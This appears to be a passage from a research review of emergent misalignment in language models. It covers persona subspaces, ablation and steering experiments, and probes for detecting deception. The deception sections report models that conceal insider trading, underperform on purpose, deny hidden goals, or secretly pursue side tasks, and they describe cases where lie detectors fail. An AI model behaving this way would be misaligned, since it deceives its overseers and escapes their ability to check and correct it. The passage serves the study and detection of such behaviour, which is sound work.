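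A single behavior can also have several parts. Political sycophancy rose by 0.248 across the EMERGE models, but the tendency to back down when a user asks "Are you sure?" changed by only 0.005. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one and praising the user have separate representations, and that steering can change each without changing the others.

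A model's internal features are not guaranteed to be simpler than its behavior, and for sycophancy they may be more complicated. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three proposed kinds of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the model's answers identified the kind 57.8% of the time, while a linear classifier on the activations separated all three perfectly from layer 14 onward. Perfect separation of 948 examples is easy to get when each activation has thousands of numbers, unless the classifier is tested on examples it was not trained on, so the paper's steering results are the better evidence.

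### Counts taken inside models

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) provide the closest internal counterpart to the EMERGE count in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They wanted to detect misalignment during training with little compute. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found a direction for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting human correction), sycophancy and confidence. Each direction was the mean difference between activations under instructions that expressed the trait and instructions that contradicted it. Every ten steps of fine-tuning, they gave the model 115 neutral questions and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction.

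Across 48 training runs, one axis explained 78.6% of the variation in the seven movements. Moving along this axis meant less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. The 78.6% is close to the 77.5% for behavior, and it implies a participation ratio between 1.51 and 1.60.

But the seven directions overlap, which makes one axis look more dominant than it is. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced the real movements with random ones of the same size, the first axis still explained up to 54.5% of the variation (the 95th percentile of 1,000 trials). When they corrected the real data for the overlap, the first axis's share fell from 78.6% to 56.9%, which implies a ratio of about 2.0 to 2.8. The dominant axis clearly exceeds the random baseline, so it is real, but the correction alone raises the internal count from slightly below the behavioral one to above it.

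They also looked at the full activations, without the seven directions. Within each model, the first component explained 36.9% to 77.9% of the variation, and the first five explained at least 96.9%. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because each model's twelve runs were three repeats on each of four datasets. If the repeats gave similar activations, three components would explain nearly all of the variation.

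The main axis, like the standard misalignment rate, is an incomplete measure of misalignment. Two Llama runs had moved almost equally far along it, but the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the one trained on subtle misinformation did so 29.2% of the time. A monitor using only this axis missed 18.9% of the dangerous checkpoints in new datasets, while one using all seven traits missed 1.8%.

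Some of the movement along the axis comes from fine-tuning in general. In Llama and Gemma, training on harmless math problems moved the activations in the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. Training Llama on safe answers to sports questions moved it 72% as far as training it on dangerous answers to the same questions. The dominance of a single axis is therefore weak evidence of how simple misalignment is.

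In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, a model that handles both images and text, on about 1,500 examples of racist answers to questions about photographs of faces. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, scoring 70.71 out of 100 for misalignment on image questions and 41.19 on text questions. They found that ten components accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation in the fine-tuned model's activations at the end of each prompt, and concluded that misalignment occupies a small subspace.

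The experiment doesn't establish that, because the components describe the model's activations as a whole, which also vary with the question's subject, wording and accompanying picture. Ten components might account for a similar share of the variation in the original model, which would make the result a fact about Gemma3-4B rather than about misalignment. It would be more informative to subtract each original activation from the corresponding fine-tuned one and count the dimensions of the differences.

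*The Assistant Axis* (2026) provides a rough baseline for healthy models. It applies principal component analysis to the average activations of models playing several hundred roles. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation, so a count of ten is well within the range for ordinary characters.

### Why the counts cannot be ranked

Putting the numbers side by side makes the mismatch plain.

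| Count | What varies | Highest possible count | Components needed for at least 60% of the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domingues and colleagues | Shifts in behavior across 104 fine-tuned models | 8 | 1 |
| Nghiem and colleagues | Movement along trait directions across 48 training runs | 7 | 1 |
| Gulati and Raval | Activations of one fine-tuned model on 2,560 samples | 2,560 | About 10 |
| *The Assistant Axis* | Average activations for different roles | Several hundred | At most 4 to 19 |

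The first two rows compare models with one another, while the third compares questions put to one model, so there is no reason to expect the same answer from both. The number of components needed to explain a given share of the variation also differs from the participation ratio. If ten components explain 60% to 70% of the variation, the ratio could be anywhere from about 2, if the first explains nearly all of that share, to about 28, if the ten are equal. The researchers chose to shortlist the ten latents that most strongly made GPT-4o misaligned, so that number is not a participation ratio, and neither is the size of Nadaf's persona subspace.

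A benchmark that measures eight behaviors can never yield more than eight dimensions, even if misaligned models differ in fifty ways, and it will yield fewer if the behaviors are closely related. Neuroscientists face the same problem. Recordings from hundreds of neurons often have only a few dimensions, and *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) shows mathematically that the complexity of the task sets an upper limit. If a monkey only ever reaches in eight directions, recording from more neurons won't raise the number of dimensions. *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (2026) adds that a recording of limited length can reflect only the patterns of activity that occurred during it. Similarly, seven trait directions and 115 neutral questions can reveal only the differences that those directions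 and questions bring out.

A fair comparison would measure internal features and behavior in the same fine-tuned models. Researchers could take the 104 EMERGE models, find one direction for each of the eight behaviors, correct for the overlap between directions, and measure how far each model's activations had moved along them. They would then subtract the same dataset averages and compute the participation ratio for both the movements and the behaviors. They could also repeat both calculations without Ministral-3-14B and Qwen3.8-27B, in case these two extreme models account for most of the shared axis.

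If the internal count were also near 1.6, features would not be simpler than behavior in the sense of having fewer dimensions. Their advantage would have to be something else, such as letting researchers change misalignment more predictably or with less damage to the model's other abilities.

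## Whether a feature can be removed without removing other things

Even if features have as many dimensions as behavior, they would be useful if researchers could use them to remove misalignment without harming the model's other abilities. Nadaf's experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct are the most detailed test of this. He found a small group of directions with a very strong effect on misalignment, but it is much less clear that they affect only misalignment.

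### Finding the directions before any harmful training

Nadaf wanted directions that reflect who the model has been told is speaking, independent of what the speaker says. So he had the model read the same text, token for token, after each of the two instructions described earlier, one presenting the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The text was an answer the model had written under a neutral instruction. Since only the instructions differed, they caused the difference in activations.

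He repeated this with 12 pairs of instructions in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. For each pair, and for each of 24 middle layers, he averaged the activations over the answer's tokens and took the difference:

δ = h̄(reckless) − h̄(careful).

This gave him 288 difference vectors per domain, each with 5,120 numbers. He then used singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis, to find the four directions that best summarize each domain's vectors. All the combinations of those four directions form that domain's rank-4 persona subspace.

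The four subspaces were similar. If the columns of U and V are the four directions for two domains, their overlap is

overlap = ¼ ‖UᵀV‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It equals 1 if the subspaces are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The average over pairs of domains was 0.513, compared with about 0.0008 (4 ÷ 5,120) for random subspaces. Some of the overlap may come from the shared wording of the instructions, which described the writer in much the same terms each time.

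Nadaf also checked whether the shared persona subspace merely captured writing style or topic. He built comparison subspaces from contrasts in style, such as formal versus casual writing, and from contrasts in topic. Only about 18% of the shared persona subspace lay inside the style subspace, and about 10% inside the topic subspace.

The extraction shows that the subspace existed before any harmful fine-tuning. It is still unclear whether the model learned it in pre-training, as Marks and colleagues would expect, because Nadaf used a model that had already been post-trained.

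### Taking the subspace out and putting it in

For the main experiment, Nadaf extracted up to four persona directions at each of three layers. He then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while ablating these directions from every activation:

h ← h − QQᵀh,

where the columns of Q are the directions. This is the ablation formula from earlier, applied to several directions at once. He turned the ablation off before testing, so the test measured what the weights had learned while the model couldn't use the subspace.

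The ablation lowered the misalignment rate from 27.7% to 0.0%, with the latter measured on 2,100 answers, and average coherence rose from about 86 to 96. Ablating a random subspace of the same size at the same layers left the rate at 27.5%.

The persona subspace overlaps with the direction for the model's default assistant character, so the ablation could have worked by disturbing that character. But the misalignment rate was still 0.0% when the overlap was removed first. The ablation also prevented misalignment after training on sports advice (0.0% instead of 25.9%) and after training for twice as long (0.024% instead of 25.3%).

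The longer run is a useful check because models sometimes learn misaligned behavior despite weaker interventions. Nadaf cites two other groups that penalized a model for using misaligned features instead of removing the features. In one case the misalignment returned during a second pass through the data, and in the other the model learned the trait through different directions.

He also injected the subspace's leading direction into the original model. At strengths of 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 times the typical length of an activation, the misalignment rates were 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, and at least 98% of answers were coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers at these strengths. At 0.50, the model mostly wrote nonsense.

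These are excellent results for a causal handle by the field's standards. The effect increases smoothly with the dose, works in both directions and doesn't appear with a random control.

### The advice that the model no longer gave

Nadaf had decided beforehand that the ablation should change the rate of the narrow behavior by no more than five percentage points. The ordinary fine-tuned model gave the kind of bad advice it had learned in 90.2% of its answers to financial questions, while the model trained with the ablation gave it in none.

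Nadaf explains that this measure can't show that the ablation destroyed the model's ability to learn the task, because he scored broad misalignment and bad financial advice on the same alignment scale. An answer to an unrelated question counted as misaligned below 30, and an answer to a financial question counted as bad advice below 50. Anything that raises alignment scores on both kinds of question will therefore lower both numbers. A model fine-tuned on *good* advice kept its behavior perfectly under the ablation, but this is weak evidence for the same reason, since the test rewarded well-aligned answers.

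The ablation would also produce the two zeros if it had kept the model from learning much at all, because the original model gives neither kind of bad answer. Evidence against this explanation would have to show that the model learned something else during the same training, which the alignment score doesn't measure.

A more basic difficulty is that giving reckless financial advice may itself be part of the reckless character. If so, no intervention could remove the character and keep the advice. Losing the advice would then be a poor measure of side effects, because a safety researcher would want to remove it too. A better measure is whether the model can still do harmless things that involve bad characters, such as writing a con artist's dialogue for a novel or recognizing reckless advice from someone else.

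Nadaf measured the side effects of a related intervention, and the result was discouraging. He found the eight directions in the model's weights along which three published misaligned models had changed most, and prevented a new fine-tune from changing the weights along them. This reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers by 0.541, compared with 0.149 for a random set of weight directions. But the model's score for playing a capable bad character on request fell from 9.31 to 3.50, while with the random set it was 9.56. Both measures used the probability the model gave to fixed answers. The intervention was specific to bad characters, but it also affected the ones that the user had asked for.

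With insecure code, the narrow behavior and the broad misalignment seem easier to separate. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in two ways. With LoRA, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 3.4% of the time. With full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, the rate was 0.3%, and the activations moved slightly away from the persona direction. They also varied how much the LoRA matrices could change. With the smallest matrices, the model gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time and wrote insecure code 1.4% of the time. With the largest, the rates were 1.3% and 5.4%.

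Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a model with little room to change uses the existing persona as a shortcut, while a model with more room learns the narrow skill directly. The insecure-code rates are low and noisy, so this is only a plausible explanation. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made the same model misaligned about 22% of the time, so extra room does not always prevent misalignment.

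### Removing the subspace later, or from the weights

Nadaf tried several other ways to use the same subspace. The last column of the table gives the rate of bad financial advice before and after each intervention.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers without it | Misaligned answers with it | Same intervention, random subspace | Bad financial advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the subspace during training | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% | 90.2% → 0.0% |
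| Ablate the subspace after training | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% | Not measured |
| Block weight updates along the subspace | 26.7% | 26.6% | Not run | 80.1% → 81.9% |
| Allow weight updates only along the subspace | 26.7% | 11.5% | Not run | 80.1% → 50.7% |

Ablating the subspace after training removed only 36% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 16.6% to 51.9%). So the subspace seems necessary for the model to become misaligned, but not for it to stay misaligned. The model may have other ways to express the behavior once it has learned it, or ablation may work less well after training. Nadaf's data are consistent with both explanations.

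Drake and Eberstadt got a somewhat larger effect in a 32-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own persona direction after training lowered the misalignment rate from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction left it at about 22%. Removing the direction at every layer lowered the rate to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent.

For the third row of the table, Nadaf filtered each training update instead of changing the activations directly. The filter kept the matrices that write into the activations from changing along the persona directions. This made no difference. The updates that cause misalignment apparently lie mostly in other directions, and the model's later computations must turn them into activity in the persona subspace. An auditor who looked for this subspace in the weights could therefore miss a change that is obvious in the activations.

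Editing the weights after training also failed. Only 0.3% of a misaligned model's weight change lay along the persona directions, and subtracting that part did not reduce misalignment. Nadaf also removed the persona subspace from the outputs of the relevant matrices, but when he repeated the original extraction, about 97% of the new persona subspace lay inside the one he had removed. The edited model began to favor misaligned answers at an injection strength of 0.15, the same as the unedited model. All of these edits used the same method of translating activation directions into weights, so a better method might still work.

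The timing and form of an intervention can reverse its effect. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the persona direction. The misalignment rate rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three training runs, while steering with random directions lowered it slightly. They attribute the rise to training having strengthened the persona to compensate for the steering. Ablation instead sets the activation's component along a direction to zero, so training has no push to compensate for.

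### Whether misaligned models share the subspace

A feature that can be removed in one model would be more useful if other misaligned models had it too. Nadaf compared the three published versions of his model that other researchers had trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. He measured how each version's activations had shifted and subtracted what the shifts had in common for other reasons. The remaining shifts had a similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.11 for adapters with random weights.

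He also found that training on financial advice raised the model's preference for misaligned answers to medical questions, and that training on medical advice did the same for financial questions. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because much of the change comes from fine-tuning in general. In a related experiment, training on a mixture of harmful data from four domains raised the log-probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers by 128, and training on a mixture of harmless data raised it by 115. But the model trained on harmful data gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the model trained on harmless data.

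Drake and Eberstadt found much less sharing. For each of four datasets, they took a persona direction from a model trained on it, and adjusted for the fact that activations vary far more along some dimensions than along others. Separate training runs on insecure code gave directions with cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. The similarity was about 0.27 between insecure code and medical advice, and between 0.03 and 0.12 for every other pair of datasets. The adjustment lowered the similarity between financial and sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04.

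The two studies differ in model size, training method and what they compared, so they don't directly contradict each other. But a raw similarity of 0.57 almost disappeared after an adjustment, which is a good reason to be cautious about high similarities in general. Drake and Eberstadt also removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice, and the model's misalignment did not fall, much as Li and colleagues found when they moved a direction between datasets. Nadaf tested ablation during training only on financial and sports advice, so his results don't show whether his subspace is also necessary for misalignment from insecure code.

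### Superposition

A model's activations can't have more directions at right angles than they have dimensions. The limit is 5,120 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but a model may need to represent far more concepts than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions by giving their features directions that overlap slightly, as Duan (2026) explains in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*.

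If feature directions overlap, changing one feature unavoidably affects others. Suppose two features have directions v₁ and v₂ of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.3. Adding 10 units of v₁ to an activation also adds 3 units along v₂. Ablating v₁ from an activation that contains only the second feature reduces that feature's strength by 0.3², or 9%. One overlap of this size may do little harm, but a direction can overlap with hundreds of others.

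Superposition may also help explain emergent misalignment. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Gouki Minegishi and colleagues found in 2026 that the closeness of features predicts whether emergent misalignment appears. A natural interpretation is that if the features for bad medical advice lie close to those for toxic characters, training that strengthens the first will also strengthen the second. This would give the training-data view a mechanism. It would also make the persona hard to isolate, because removing it would affect nearby features too.

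### Steering one latent at a time

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to help with this problem by separating overlapping features into latents. But recent experiments show that steering with a single latent is often less precise than the latent's description suggests.

Duan steered four language models with 300 latents each and measured whether each latent changed the model's next-word predictions in the same way across many texts. A score of 1 means the change always fell along the same line. On new texts, the groups of latents he tested averaged 0.54 to 0.61 in GPT-2-small and 0.80 to 0.88 in Pythia-70M, both tiny models by current standards. The averages were only about 0.2 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. He used a different type of sparse autoencoder in each of the larger models, so the difference may not be due to size.

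He also counted how many latents in a later layer each intervention disturbed, relative to the size of its main effect. Simple measurements made before steering, such as how crowded a latent's direction is by its neighbors, helped predict which latents would have fewer side effects. In Llama, the latents with the best predicted scores disturbed about a quarter fewer others than those with the worst. The most useful measurement varied by model, so there is no general rule for picking a latent with few side effects.

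Removing latents gives similarly uneven results. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed one latent at a time from Gemma-2-2B in up to 64 texts. They had enough data to analyze 10,632 latents related to facts about cities and countries, from three sparse autoencoders. Only 25 of these consistently changed the model's next-token scores in a single direction. Depending on the autoencoder, 14% to 36% had effects mostly confined to a few directions. Among latents that help the model copy words or follow rules in a prompt, 3 of 239 had a single consistent direction.

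These latents can still be important. When Hoang and colleagues removed nine of them together, accuracy on a word-labeling task fell from 100% to 18.4%. When they removed nine other latents that were active about as often and as strongly, accuracy averaged 93.6%.

Despite these results, a persona latent may still have a consistent effect on behavior. A reckless character would recommend a robbery in answer to one question and skipping a prescription in answer to another, so the affected words should differ even if the character is the same. The results are a bigger problem for predicting exactly what a model will do after steering, or for confirming that steering changed nothing else.

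### Neighboring latents

A latent's apparent strength may also depend on its neighbors. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered with latents related to refusing harmful requests and measured the smallest push that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. Latents in crowded neighborhoods tended to need smaller pushes. The clearest case was in Gemma-2-9B, where the rank correlation between crowding and the necessary push was −0.546.

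Their explanation follows from superposition. Steering along a latent also pushes partway along its neighbors, and if these are also related to refusal, they add to the effect. In one set of 73 latents, the neighbors of the easily steered ones were 3.4 times as aligned with the general refusal direction as the neighbors of the others. The pattern disappeared in the last layers of Gemma-2-2B and did not hold within the steerable latents of Qwen3-8B. Khan and colleagues did not measure what else the neighbors did, so it is unclear whether the latents that are easiest to steer also have the most side effects.

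Something similar could be happening with persona latents. The ten latents that Wang and colleagues selected in GPT-4o point in more similar directions than random latents do, so steering with the toxic persona latent may also push several of the others. The Gemma 3 latent that Vetter and colleagues used to induce misalignment 62% of the time may likewise have pushed similar latents. Steering with either latent would still cause misalignment, but part of the effect would come from those other latents.

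One reason neighbors are so similar is that a sparse autoencoder often splits a concept among several latents. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) found in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* that the usual rankings of latents miss some useful members of these groups. Adding close neighbors to the chosen latents improved steering in all 24 of their comparisons. The largest gain was 4.5 percentage points, in a test of making Llama-2-7B less toxic, but most were under two points. Because of splitting, ablating one latent may leave the concept's other latents in place, so a small effect doesn't show that the concept is unimportant.

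### Side effects on other behaviors

Most of these experiments measure changes in words or latents, but Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured changes in behavior. They found a mean-difference direction for each of 67 behaviors, such as giving thorough answers, refusing or admitting uncertainty. About 50 of the directions worked as intended in each of their three models (two sizes of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-7B). They steered each model with the directions that worked in it and had a judge model score every answer on all 67 behaviors.

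A third to a half of the tested pairs showed a side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects for a typical direction. The median side effect changed the judge's score by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Steering Gemma-3-4B to take more initiative changed 36 other behaviors, while steering it to detect harmful intent changed only 9.

The side effects were not always symmetrical. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. When both directions in a pair clearly affected each other, the effects were opposite 18% to 26% of the time. Cosine similarity is the same in both orders, so it can't predict these cases. Measures of similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Low similarity to the refusal direction is a common safety check, but it was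 no evidence that steering along a direction would not affect refusals.

Ong and colleagues also found that the side effects had few dimensions, with a participation ratio of 4.6 to 4.9, compared with 23 to 26 for shuffled data. One pattern, in which answers become longer and more elaborate or shorter and plainer, accounted for about 64% of the variation. By the formula in the previous section, a component that large would keep the ratio below 2.5, so the reported ratio and the 64% figure probably describe different versions of the data. The number of dimensions is small either way.

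Without steering, the largest pattern accounted for only 8.6% to 10.0% of the variation in the answers' scores, so the simplicity came mostly from steering. This suggests another reason to be careful with the finding that eight bad behaviors rise together in the EMERGE models. Intervening on a model may make its behaviors move together even if they otherwise vary quite independently.

Steering a model may not have fewer side effects than asking it to behave differently. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared steering methods on two Gemma 2 models and found that side effects generally grew as steering became more effective, though some weak interventions improved performance on other tests. When the comparison included eleven kinds of side effect, no method of steering activations was better overall than an ordinary written instruction. A misaligned model might ignore an instruction,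 so instructions can't replace internal control for every purpose, but they are a natural baseline for any claim that a feature offers control with fewer side effects.

### Better controls

Because of superposition, ablating any four directions removes a little of many features. Ablating a random subspace as a control tests whether this general damage could explain the result. In Nadaf's experiment it couldn't, because ablating the random subspace reduced misalignment by less than 1%.

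But a random subspace is a weak control, because the model hardly uses it. In 5,120 dimensions, the component of an activation along a random direction is typically about 1% of the activation's length. The persona subspace met Nadaf's rule for choosing his main intervention, which required a typical component of at least 5% along at least one of its directions, so ablating it removed far more of what the model was computing than ablating a random one. He acknowledges that he didn't run a control matched for how much the model uses the subspace, and that he drew only one random subspace.

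In Ong and colleagues' results, random directions changed the judge's scores by only about 0.007, roughly one-thirtieth of the median side effect of a real direction. If the test were only to have a larger effect than a random direction, a direction for short answers would seem to control dozens of behaviors that have little to do with length. A large gap between a feature and a random control is good evidence that the model uses the feature, but little evidence of what else the feature does.

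Some studies used better controls. Hoang and colleagues compared their chosen latents with others that were active equally often and strongly. Drake and Eberstadt compared their transplanted persona direction with a sentiment direction of the same length. The persona direction produced misaligned answers 3.55% of the time and the sentiment direction 0.38%, so not just any meaningful direction would have had the same effect.

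Nadaf could run a similar test for ablation with the style and topic subspaces he has already extracted. If ablating the style subspace during training left the misalignment rate near 27.7%, that would be much stronger evidence that the persona subspace is special. If the rate fell to zero, the persona ablation probably works by disrupting learning.

A fairer control still wouldn't measure side effects. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring the target behavior at several strengths, the behaviors that should stay the same, and any general loss of ability. Nadaf has good data on the first, but he ran no broad test of ability on the model he trained with the ablation.

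One could fill much of this gap by adding harmless lessons to the bad financial advice, such as new facts or an unusual answer format, and scoring them separately from alignment. If the model learned these lessons under the ablation, a failure to learn couldn't explain the zero misalignment rate. One could then ask the model to write a convincing con artist for a novel. If it no longer could, the subspace would control bad characters in general, not only the misaligned assistant.

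## Whether features that detect deception also control it

An auditor who only wants to know whether a model is lying needs a good marker of deception. The auditor doesn't have to remove anything from the model, so side effects matter less. Researchers have trained probes to detect deception and have steered models toward or away from it. They have repeatedly found that a direction that works well for one of these purposes can work poorly for the other.

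### A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions

Many recent studies of deception probes start from a probe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The researchers insert a simple statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", as the model's answer in two conversations. The system prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person in one and a dishonest person in the other. They record the activations at each token of the answer except the last five, so that the probe can't learn whether the finished statement is true. They then train a classifier to predict which instruction the model received. Since the answer is identical in both conversations, the probe has to use whatever the instruction changed inside the model.

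This probe was trained only on simple facts, but it scored above 0.96 on tests that included concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on capability evaluations.

These scores are AUCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Suppose a probe gives three deceptive answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest answers 0.5 and 0.2. The deceptive answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a probe with an AUC below 0.5 tends to score honest answers higher than deceptive ones.

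A probe with a high AUC may still catch no lies in practice, because AUC doesn't depend on where the alarm threshold is set. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on similar instruction pairs in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested it on answers in which the model denied knowing something hazardous that it did know. The AUC was 0.936, but at a threshold that flags 1% of answers to ordinary requests, the probe flagged none of the 139 lies.

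### One probe on ten datasets

Natarajan and colleagues tried the generic instruction pair on ten deception datasets with another model, Gemma 2 9B, and got an average AUC of only 0.689. They then trained probes on dozens of other instruction pairs, some aimed at specific types of deception, such as concealment, bluffing or yielding to pressure. The single probe that did best on a small validation set averaged 0.721. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

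| What the model does | Generic probe | Best type-specific probe |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to convince a user of a claim | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writes disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeats a lie about a fact it knows | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Underperforms on purpose | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lies under pressure about a fact it knows | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The 0.797 is somewhat too high because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each dataset using results from that same dataset. But luck doesn't fully explain which probe did best. When they picked the best of 16 probes on one half of a dataset and tested all 16 on the other half, the same probe came first 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance.

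Natarajan and colleagues also trained a probe on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the rest, and its AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So the activations nearly always contain something that separates honest answers from deceptive ones, but a direction that works on one dataset may do badly on another. They conclude that deception takes several forms inside a model, and they advise developers to build a probe for the form that worries them most.

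A probe trained and tested on the same dataset can tell honest answers from deceptive ones by anything that differs between them, including the style of the prompts. A near-perfect score of 0.993 therefore doesn't establish that the probe is detecting deception.

### What the probes respond to

Another explanation for the poor transfer is that the instruction pairs train a probe to detect the wrong thing. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes in different ways and found that the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts accounted for 2.5%. They take this to mean that the probes detect an intention to deceive, but the probes could instead be detecting something else that the instructions change, such as whether the model is doing as it was told.

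One of their own examples suggests this. A system prompt made the model a Boeing spokesperson who had to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. When the model went against this role and answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, the generic probe scored the answer as deceptive.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated truth from obedience in Llama 3.3 70B. They asked easy questions with a formatting instruction, then paired a correct answer that broke the instruction with a wrong answer that followed it. For example, when the instruction was to put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, the correct answer was "(13)" and the wrong one "[11]". Goldowsky-Dill's probe had an AUC of 0.170, which means that it rated the wrong answer as more truthful in 83% of pairs.

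They also had models play flat-earthers, astrologers and other characters who reject established facts. The probe's AUC was 0.862 when the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from these characters, but 0.438 when both answers followed the same character prompt. Much of the probe's earlier success apparently came from detecting the prompt.

To address this, they trained a probe on simple facts, including some for which the system prompt demanded the wrong answer, so that obeying the prompt no longer coincided with telling the truth. This probe is still a single direction, and its AUC on the shared-prompt test was 0.976. Some of the heterogeneity that Natarajan and colleagues found may therefore come from the training data. But removing known confusions does not guarantee a reliable probe. In Gemma 4, one earlier probe scored almost perfectly on all the tests for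 those confusions, yet scored 0.171 when the true and false answers shared a character prompt.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. Half of the transcripts contain a statement that the model had good reason to believe was false. The probes combine activations from several layers. The best probe had an AUC of 0.987 on a test in which an agent secretly pursues a side task, slightly better than the strongest language model that monitored the agent's actions (0.977).

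In another experiment, two model organisms gave the same denial of a hidden goal that only one of them had, so nobody could tell from the text which was lying. A probe separated their activations with an AUC of 0.995. However, the organisms have different weights, so some of the separation might come from other differences between them.

Comparing true and false denials within one organism avoids this problem. The probe's AUC was then between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight organisms, and between 0.63 and 0.83 for the other three. Comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying a lie did about as well, with a median AUC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

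Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one of these organisms to have a hidden goal only when the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. Their probe caught 94% of its false denials of having the goal to enterprise customers, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free-tier users. They suggest that the character the model plays for free users doesn't "believe" it has the goal. If so, even an excellent probe can detect only what the model represents as false at the time, so its score depends on which persona is active.

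These probes have a narrower target than those of Natarajan and colleagues. They are meant to detect statements that the model believes to be false, which leaves out deception by misleading emphasis or omission. The narrower target may partly explain why they transfer so well.

### Choosing the right part of the activations

Even a narrow dataset may contain the information needed to detect other kinds of deception. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probe's AUC was 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance.

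The researchers then found the 100 principal components that capture the most variation in the training activations, and searched for the few that helped most on each new dataset. With 8 to 15 components, probes trained only on the role-play data reached about 0.93 on the insider-trading reports and 0.83 on underperformance, compared with 0.936 and 0.869 for probes trained directly on those datasets. The original probe had failed because it gave weight to components that mattered only for role-play.

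The search used labeled examples from the new datasets, so it shows what is possible with those labels but not what an auditor could do without them. When Yoo and Skapars had a language model choose components from descriptions of the texts that activate them, the AUCs were 0.881 and 0.662. Only five components appeared in the best set for more than one dataset, which fits the view that kinds of deception overlap without sharing one direction. Yoo and Skapars did not test whether removing any of these components would change what the model does, so the components may indicate deception without controlling it.

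### Deception with and without an instruction

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) tested both detection and control in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the instructed setting, the system prompt gave the model a fact and told it to answer honestly, fabricate or omit. In the spontaneous setting, it gave the model a fact and a reason to hide it. In one scenario, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a failed guard has injured a worker, and reporting the failure will bring heavy fines. The user then asks whether a guard failure caused an injury.

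The mean-difference directions for the two settings, computed over the answer tokens, had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with 0.011 for unrelated directions. A component shared by both settings would therefore make up roughly half of each direction's squared length.

Probes trained on spontaneous deception classified instructed answers with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on honest and deceptive answers) of 0.980. The best probe trained on instructed deception and tested on spontaneous deception reached 0.893.

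Luikham then steered the model with each direction while it answered the spontaneous scenarios. Some directions came from the answer tokens and others from the last token of the prompt. A judge model scored each answer for deception from 0 to 100. The table gives the average scores for steering toward honesty and toward deception at the same strength.

| Source of the direction | Fabrication, toward honesty | Fabrication, toward deception | Omission, toward honesty | Omission, toward deception |
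|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.2 | 6.2 | 49.7 | 49.7 |
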